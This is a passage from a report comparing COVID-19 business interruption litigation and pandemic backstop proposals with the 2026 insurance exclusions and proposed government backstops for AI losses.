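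The court found that the policies' period of restoration did not support Cincinnati's position. The period ended when the owner rebuilt or after twelve months, whichever came first, so an owner with nothing to rebuild could reasonably expect twelve months of cover. The judges also noted that more than 80% of business interruption policies excluded viruses, so a customer whose policy did not would expect to be covered. Justice Anita Earls wrote that defining essential terms was the insurer's job, according to ABC News' *North Carolina justices rule for restaurants in COVID-19 claims*.

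In the other case, Cato persuaded the court that it too had suffered a physical loss. But it got nothing, because its policy from Zurich excluded contamination and defined this to include the presence of a virus.

The law firm McGuireWoods (2024) argues that the restaurants' win rests on rules that nearly every state follows and that many other courts ignored. That claim is too strong, because courts read a term against the insurer only when it is ambiguous, and most courts thought "physical" was clear. It is hard to call them obviously wrong, although the split suggests that Cincinnati could have avoided much of the dispute by adding a sentence to its policy.

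Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) predicts that the ruling will cost insurers little, because the deadline for new suits in North Carolina has passed and many policies have virus exclusions. Courts are still deciding some older suits. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled for four businesses in Durham, North Carolina, according to Mealey's *Judge Rules For Durham, N.C. Restaurants As To Liability* (2026). The judge also found that their insurer had acted in bad faith and engaged in unfair trade practices, which can triple the damages in that state.

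### FCA v Arch

UK courts settled the main questions about these claims in about seven months. In June 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders against eight insurers, using 21 sample policies. The result could affect some 700 types of policy and 370,000 policyholders. The case concerned policies with extensions for disease or closure by the authorities, so it did not help most small British firms, which had cover only for interruptions caused by property damage.

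A typical disease clause covered income lost because of a notifiable disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, within 25 miles of the premises. The clause didn't require physical damage. It also didn't name the diseases, so these policies began to cover COVID-19, with no change in wording, when the government made it notifiable in March 2020. One hotel, whose policy had a fixed list of diseases, argued unsuccessfully that the listed disease "plague" included COVID-19.

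Insurers' main defence was that local COVID-19 cases had not caused businesses' losses. Judges usually ask whether a loss would have happened "but for" the insured event, and the government would still have imposed a national lockdown even if nobody within 25 miles of a particular pub had caught the disease.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2021. It agreed that the clause covered only the effects of cases within the radius, but held that ministers had acted because of all the cases in the country, and that each case was an equally effective cause of the restrictions. The judges compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary, but it would be absurd to say that nobody caused the fall. A business therefore needed to show only that at least one person within the radius had COVID-19 when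 the government acted. The insurers' argument would also have meant that cover shrank as a disease spread, which customers would be unlikely to expect from disease insurance.

The judges also overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged by Hurricane Katrina. That decision had cut the hotel's payment because the hurricane had emptied the city, so the hotel would have had few guests even if undamaged. Two of the judges in *Arch*, Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, had helped to make the 2010 decision. After *Arch*, insurers could not reduce a payment by pointing to other effects of the same pandemic.

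By early 2022 insurers had paid more than £1 billion on such claims, according to the FCA's figures. Later cases extended the ruling and dealt with its limits. In 2022 the owner of the Wolseley restaurant in London won under a clause covering danger within a mile of its premises. In 2024 the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to clauses that required a case of the disease at the premises. Other disputes were about how many separate losses a pub chain could claim, since each had its own payout limit. The Court of Appeal also held in 2024 that the outbreak could count as a single "catastrophe" under a reinsurance contract, which let an insurer of nurseries recover part of its payouts from its reinsurer.

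A closed restaurant in Ohio and one in Leeds suffered much the same loss. In Ohio, the dispute was about whether anything had happened to the building. In the UK, disease clauses didn't require damage to the building, so the dispute was only about causation, and policyholders won. Insurers in both countries had used the same wording in thousands of policies, so one court's interpretation could change what they owed on all of them. Shared wording is therefore another source of accumulation risk, which would exist even if the underlying losses were independent.

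### The AI exclusions of 2026

Most existing policies do not mention AI, but they may still cover AI losses because they do not exclude them. This is called silent coverage. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have been paying for AI losses on this basis under ordinary liability and cyber policies. In January 2026, ISO, which had written the virus exclusion twenty years earlier, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

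These exclusions apply to commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures other people or damages their property. The virus exclusion applied to property policies, which cover a business's own losses. The table below is based on Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Its last row describes a broader exclusion written by the insurer Berkley.

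| Exclusion | Policies it applies to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
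| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over any use or development of AI, failure to spot other people's AI content, and breaches of legal duties about AI |

The words "arising out of" in AI exclusions may cause as much trouble as "physical loss" did. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could invoke the exclusion. But US courts generally read exclusions narrowly, as Jones Day notes in *"A-Eye" on Coverage*. As of July 2026, there was no leading case on AI exclusions.

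The definitions are also open to dispute. The broadest ISO form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". Lyons worries that a faulty AI camera on a production line could pass thousands of defective goods, turning one mistake into thousands of claims. If passing an item does not count as a "response", the new exclusion leaves the insurer exposed to those claims. Berkley's definition avoids this ambiguity by including any machine-based system that infers predictions or decisions from its input, so it would seem to include even spam filters.

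Insurers have moved quickly to seek approval for such wording. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries by April. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among those that had filed by then.

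That title overstates the evidence, because an approved filing only allows an insurer to add the exclusion to its policies. In July Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The research organisation RAND had no figures either when it published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* in September. As Hinton (2026) describes in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, such as Munich Re, and those whose policies do not mention them. RAND judged the last group to be the largest, though it identified that group by elimination.

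Insurers have reason to stay silent about AI, because broad exclusions may drive away customers, nearly all of whom now use it somewhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warning that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". But silence is riskier now that a standard exclusion exists. The North Carolina judges held it against Cincinnati that most of its competitors had excluded viruses, and a court could reason the same way about an insurer that left out the AI exclusion. Most courts rejected that inference for COVID-19, but they could do so because the claims had already failed the physical-loss test. A claim from someone injured by an AI-controlled machine would easily pass that test.

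### Income lost in an AI outage

Suppose a retailer takes orders through an outside AI model, and the provider withdraws the model for three days. The retailer's shops, stock and computers are undamaged. Under the reading most US courts adopted in the COVID-19 cases, its property policy would pay nothing, with or without an AI exclusion. In *Six Tips for Evaluating and Mitigating AI-Related Business Interruption Risk*, Palanda (2026) also uses these cases to warn that conventional policies may not cover such losses.

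The retailer would probably lose even in North Carolina. The restaurants there won because they could not physically use property at their insured premises, but the retailer has lost access to a model that runs in another company's data centre. It might have a claim if a fire at that data centre had caused the outage, since some property policies cover damage at a supplier. Jones Day is more hopeful and suggests that property or cyber cover may pay when an AI failure disrupts a logistics platform. After the COVID-19 rulings, cyber cover seems the more likely of the two to pay.

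Cyber policies do not usually require physical damage, and many cover a supplier's outage after a waiting period of several hours. Like a bond triggered by an outage, though, this cover may pay nothing if the model stays online but gives the retailer bad sales forecasts. Palanda notes that AI losses often arise this way, and suggests policies that specifically cover algorithmic errors.

Insurers that write such policies will have to be careful about causation. A policy might, for example, cover income lost when an error by the customer's AI agent leads the provider to suspend the model. If similar errors at 5,000 firms led to a worldwide suspension, an English court could follow *Arch* and treat each error as a cause. The insurers would then owe all 5,000 firms for the whole suspension, although they had priced the cover for isolated mistakes. They could avoid this by excluding suspensions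 that affect many customers, but customers need cover most for those suspensions.

### Are the fears about AI insurance exaggerated?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that "silent" liability insurance, meaning policies that don't mention AI, already covers much of the risk. Policies that expressly cover AI losses are still rare, but so were cyber policies at first, and they put the US cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion now. That figure seems high, since Munich Re's estimate for the whole world in 2025 was about the same. They also want courts to consider different kinds of AI liability separately, so that a problem with one need not affect the others.

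A liability policy that covers bodily injury can cover an injury caused by AI without any new theory of physical loss, and the lockdown cases don't cast doubt on that. But silent cover is a weak reason for optimism, because insurers can remove it at renewal, as most did with viruses after 2006. A policyholder may also spend years in court before learning what cover is left, and the North Carolina restaurants waited more than four years.

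The pandemic also showed that the market does not always fill the gap left by an exclusion. PathogenRX came twelve years after the standard virus exclusion, and almost nobody bought it. Cyber insurance had an easier start because data breaches are common and laws require companies to report them, so customers could see what they were paying for. Everyday AI losses look more like data breaches than pandemics. According to a study cited by Insurance Journal, US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that growth should create demand for cover. Specialist insurers already sell AI cover, but CSIS reports that their limits stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

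Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about ordinary AI liability. But their precedent, cyber insurance, is much less reassuring about a failure that hits thousands of companies at once, because cyber insurers have grown partly by refusing to cover some losses of that kind. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An AI insurance market could grow in the same way, by covering a chatbot's mistakes but excluding losses from the collapse of the model behind it.

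## Government backstops for pandemics, and the proposals for AI

A government can borrow far more than insurers hold in capital and spread the repayments over decades. It can therefore offer a backstop, a promise to pay losses above a level that private insurers bear. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002. In May 2020 Carolyn Maloney, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed another for pandemics.

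### The terrorism law and the pandemic bill

Before September 2001, ordinary American property policies generally covered terrorism at no extra charge. After the attacks, insurers excluded it. Many bank loans required cover that borrowers could no longer buy, and Trout and colleagues report that the lack of cover grounded airlines and halted large construction projects. "You couldn't even insure a hot dog stand," Maloney recalled in Insurance Journal's *Lawmaker Details Federal Reinsurance for Pandemic Business Interruption, Event Losses* (2020). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the Treasury share their losses from a large attack.

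Maloney's Pandemic Risk Insurance Act (H.R. 7011) used the same structure with more generous federal terms. The comparison below draws on Eversheds Sutherland's *Pandemic Risk Reinsurance Program introduced in Congress* and *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021), a report from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research organisation.

| | TRIA | Pandemic bill |
|---|---|---|
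| Insurers' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Industry losses that trigger federal payments | $200 million | $250 million |
| Each insurer's deductible | 20% of the prior year's premiums | 5% of the prior year's premiums |
| Federal share above the deductible | 80% | 95% |
| Yearly cap | $100 billion | $750 billion |
| Recovery of federal costs | Surcharges on later policies | None |

The deductible depends on premiums from most kinds of property and casualty insurance, not just business interruption. Suppose an insurer collected $2 billion in such premiums last year and now owes $1.1 billion in pandemic claims. It pays a $100 million deductible plus 5% of the remaining $1 billion, or $150 million in all, and the Treasury pays the other $950 million. Under TRIA's terms, the same insurer would pay $400 million plus 20% of the remaining $700 million, for a total of $540 million.

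The main insurance trade groups opposed the bill anyway. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said the pandemic was like "having 9/11 every day for 60 days or 90 days". The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation doubted that enough insurers would volunteer, since those that joined would carry more of the risk if others stayed out. The deductible and the cap applied to each calendar year, so an insurer might have to pay its deductible more than once in a long pandemic. Insurers also had too few claims adjusters to examine millions of claims at once.

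The bill might also have left businesses paying for federally backed cover and collecting nothing. Jason Schupp, an insurance lawyer who founded the Centers for Better Insurance, pointed out that it left insurers free to deny claims for lack of physical damage. Participating insurers would have had to offer pandemic cover on much the same terms as their cover for other events, and those terms usually required physical loss. The bill would have overridden these insurers' virus exclusions, but most US courts later rejected COVID-19 claims even under policies without such exclusions.

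### The insurers' plan and Chubb's plan

Three trade groups proposed a Business Continuity Protection Program instead. Businesses would buy protection from the federal government, and insurance agents would only sell it. Once the president declared a viral emergency, the government would automatically pay up to 80% of a customer's payroll and operating expenses for up to three months. Businesses wouldn't have to prove physical damage or wait for an adjuster.

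The Committee put the maximum cost at between $612 billion and just over $1 trillion. That range is probably too high. It assumes that every small business takes part, and it relies on an estimate, by one of the trade groups behind the plan, of monthly losses from the start of the pandemic, when closures were at their worst. The groups did not say what businesses would pay. Low premiums would leave taxpayers with most of the cost, while high ones would deter buyers. The three months of cover would also have been short for COVID-19. Maloney said the plan would not pass.

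Chubb, a large insurer, thought the industry could carry some of the risk. Its plan would pay businesses with up to 500 employees a fixed sum based on payroll after a 14-day wait. Every insurer that sold business interruption cover would have to take part. Insurers would bear 6% of the first $250 billion in losses, rising to 12% over twenty years. The government would pay the rest of that $250 billion and the next $500 billion. A second, voluntary programme would offer larger companies up to $50 million each in cover.

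Businesses that declined Chubb's cover would give up other federal pandemic aid. The Committee doubted that politicians would withhold that aid in a crisis. It also warned that insurers might stop selling business interruption cover if the law forced them to include pandemics. Even after twenty years, insurers would bear at most $60 billion of the two programmes' $1.15 trillion, or about 5%, so they may add little beyond selling the policies.

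### What governments did instead

Maloney's bill had 30 sponsors, all Democrats, and died in the House Financial Services Committee, according to LegiScan's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (2020). She introduced a new version in late 2021, but Congress did not pass that either.

By then Congress had paid for much of the damage. The Paycheck Protection Program, which made loans that small businesses did not have to repay if they spent the money on payroll and similar costs, had disbursed $762 billion by April 2021, slightly more than the yearly cap in Maloney's bill. No business had paid a premium for this support. The Committee noted that Congress had set up the programme quickly, so an insurance scheme arranged in advance might have saved little time. It recommended a small version of the trade groups' plan to cover the first weeks of a pandemic, followed by relief designed for the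 specific disease.

The UK government did offer cover, but only to particular industries. Film producers could not raise money without insurance, and insurers had stopped covering COVID-19. In 2020 the government created a £500 million fund that compensated producers for delayed or abandoned shoots, up to £5 million each, for a fee of 1% of the budget. It supported more than 1,000 productions. A scheme for live events, launched in September 2021, worked more like TRIA. Insurers at Lloyd's sold the policies and the government reinsured them, with more than £750 million available. Few organisers bought the policies, which cost 5% of the sum insured and paid only if legal restrictions forced a cancellation, not if performers fell ill or tickets went unsold.

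### How much cover AI developers can buy

OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to CSIS. In mature lines such as property insurance, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A captive can make a company set money aside, but it adds no outside capital unless it buys reinsurance.

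Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also wrote that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance had not fully paid for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company had promised some indemnities with no upper limit.

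Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The warning is therefore weak evidence that such a disaster is likely. The point about insurance capacity is more credible, because it fits the coverage developers have managed to buy.

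### Borrowing from nuclear power

CSIS and Trout and colleagues both want a backstop for AI modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because insurers would not cover commercial reactors on their own. It divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers:

1. Ordinary insurance pays the first $500 million or so.
2. All reactor operators together pay roughly the next $13 billion, through charges that fall due only after an accident.
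3. The government stands behind both.

The third layer is vaguer than the other two. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the first two layers, and Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary if damages exceed that cap, but it has not committed a fixed sum.

Under an AI version, developers and their insurers would cover the first losses, the industry would share the next layer, and the government would pay only for losses above that. CSIS says Trout and colleagues sketched a first layer of $500 million and a second in the low tens of billions. In the report by Trout and colleagues, those amounts describe nuclear power, and the proportions in the AI diagram are labeled illustrative.

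The first layer would be small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so $500 million is less than six days of revenue. The second layer would be harder to fund than it is for nuclear power. A $13 billion layer would require $130 million from each of about a hundred reactors, but $2.6 billion from each of five AI developers.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but wait for loss data before setting its size. It also wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years in a roughly $1.4 billion dispute over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack. A definition can also be too narrow, as with the pandemic bonds, which had very precise conditions and paid late.

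(Both groups have interests here. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. CSIS's report had funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors for AI, and a member of Fathom's staff is among Trout's co-authors.)

### Did private pandemic cover follow a government promise?

CSIS argues that private insurers covered nuclear, terrorism and pandemic risk only after a government had agreed to absorb the catastrophic losses. Its examples are all nuclear or terrorism schemes. The claim is wrong for pandemics in the United States, because Congress never agreed to absorb those losses. Insurers had also sold some pandemic cover without a government backstop, including Wimbledon's cancellation policy and the swaps they wrote for the World Bank.

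A weaker version of the claim may still be true. Private pandemic cover stayed rare and expensive, and nobody knows whether Maloney's bill would have changed that. The UK's live events scheme is the nearest test. Insurers sold policies once the government reinsured them, but few customers bought them.

Backstops for terrorism and film production may have worked because lenders and investors insisted on insurance, so work stopped without it. Few lenders demanded pandemic cover, and most businesses had managed without it for years. This suggests that businesses will buy AI cover under a backstop only if customers or lenders start to require it. CSIS expects them to, because many companies already refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. So far, though, businesses have adopted AI quickly while relying mostly on policies that do not mention it.

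### An operator to inspect, and thousands of users

A pandemic has no operator whom an insurer could inspect or charge, and an insured business such as a restaurant can do almost nothing to prevent an outbreak. AI catastrophes would often begin with a model from one of a few known companies, whose testing and security affect the risk. A backstop for AI could therefore charge those companies and require precautions in return. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models, which no private evaluator could produce.

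AI is less like nuclear power when a failure spreads. A reactor accident happens in one place, and the law directs claims to the operator. An AI fault could cause losses at thousands of businesses that each use the model differently, and most of them could recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports comparable terms elsewhere, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A firm that pays $50,000 a year for a model and loses $2 million through a fault could claim at most $50,000. Ten thousand such firms would lose $20 billion but could claim only $500 million, so the industry and government layers might pay nothing.

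Congress could instead back the insurers of the businesses that use AI, as Maloney's bill would have done for pandemics. That would cover the businesses' losses, but developers would pay nothing towards them unless the law charged them separately. Trout and colleagues discuss making developers exclusively liable for certain catastrophes, which would direct every claim to the developer. Such a law would have to override the contracts. Neither they nor CSIS has settled how to divide the cost between developers and users. A backstop could easily leave most of the damage uncovered if Congress copied the nuclear law too closely.

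### Would a backstop make developers careless?

Trout and colleagues describe TRIA as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear law because under it the industry pays before the government does. They also argue that refusing to promise a backstop would not remove the moral hazard. Governments rescue important industries and relieve disaster victims anyway, so developers may already expect taxpayers to absorb the worst losses. In return for a formal promise, the government could at least demand premiums and safeguards.

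The Paycheck Protection Program supports the view that governments pay without having promised to, but the businesses it helped had not caused the pandemic. After an AI disaster, Congress could compensate the victims and let the responsible developer go bankrupt. A formal backstop for developers' liability might protect the developer too, which would create new moral hazard. CSIS says a backstop that never pays out would cost nothing. That is true of the federal budget, but the promise could still make developers or their insurers less careful.

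Private insurance raises the same difficulty. Trout, who led the writing of the industry report, sets out a simple model in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Buying insurance weakens a company's reason to take care, while its insurer's efforts to prevent losses strengthen it. An insurer can charge risky customers more, leave them with part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse cover until they improve. Insurance improves safety only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

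Trout thinks prospects are best for rare catastrophes, because ordinary incentives are weakest there. Customers will abandon an unreliable chatbot, but they are less likely to punish a developer for creating a small risk of disaster for strangers. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so if a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss.

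Insurers have a mixed record as safety inspectors. Cyber insurers competed on price and imposed shallow security requirements, according to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS cites. Their routine reimbursement of ransoms may have helped finance more attacks. The record is more encouraging in nuclear power, where much of the credit goes to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. Its members bear one another's losses, so each has a reason to insist that the others run their plants safely.

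Trout therefore proposes a law requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine losses. The law would bar single-company captives and encourage developers to form a mutual. The mutual could also pay for safety research that helps every member, which no developer has enough reason to fund alone. This is a better idea than requiring general AI liability cover, which might repeat the cyber insurers' failures. But an AI mutual would have only a few members. A flaw common to their models could cause losses for several at once, and even an accident at one might turn the public against them all, cutting their revenue just as the mutual asked them for money. Rivals might also refuse to let one another's inspectors see their newest models. Trout and colleagues would bring in outside insurers and reinsurers for their expertise, but do not expect them to supply most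 of the capital.

### Losses beyond any state's means

Some disasters would exceed every layer. Trout and colleagues put the direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone, and they discuss AI-assisted bioterrorism as a possible cause of losses on that scale. The $750 billion cap in Maloney's bill is less than 7.5% of that amount. Anthropic's prospectus also mentions "existential risks to humanity", which might leave no one to compensate.

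For such disasters, insurance is useful only if it makes them less likely. But an insurer that can lose at most $500 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 billion one. Its inspections may still help, because weak security can lead to both. Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, would instead raise the damages that courts award after smaller accidents. If an accident did $10 million of harm but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion, the expected loss was about $10 billion, and a court could base damages on that figure. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that nobody could pay for, but it would also make their liability harder to insure. The scholars whom Trout and colleagues cite disagree about whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.
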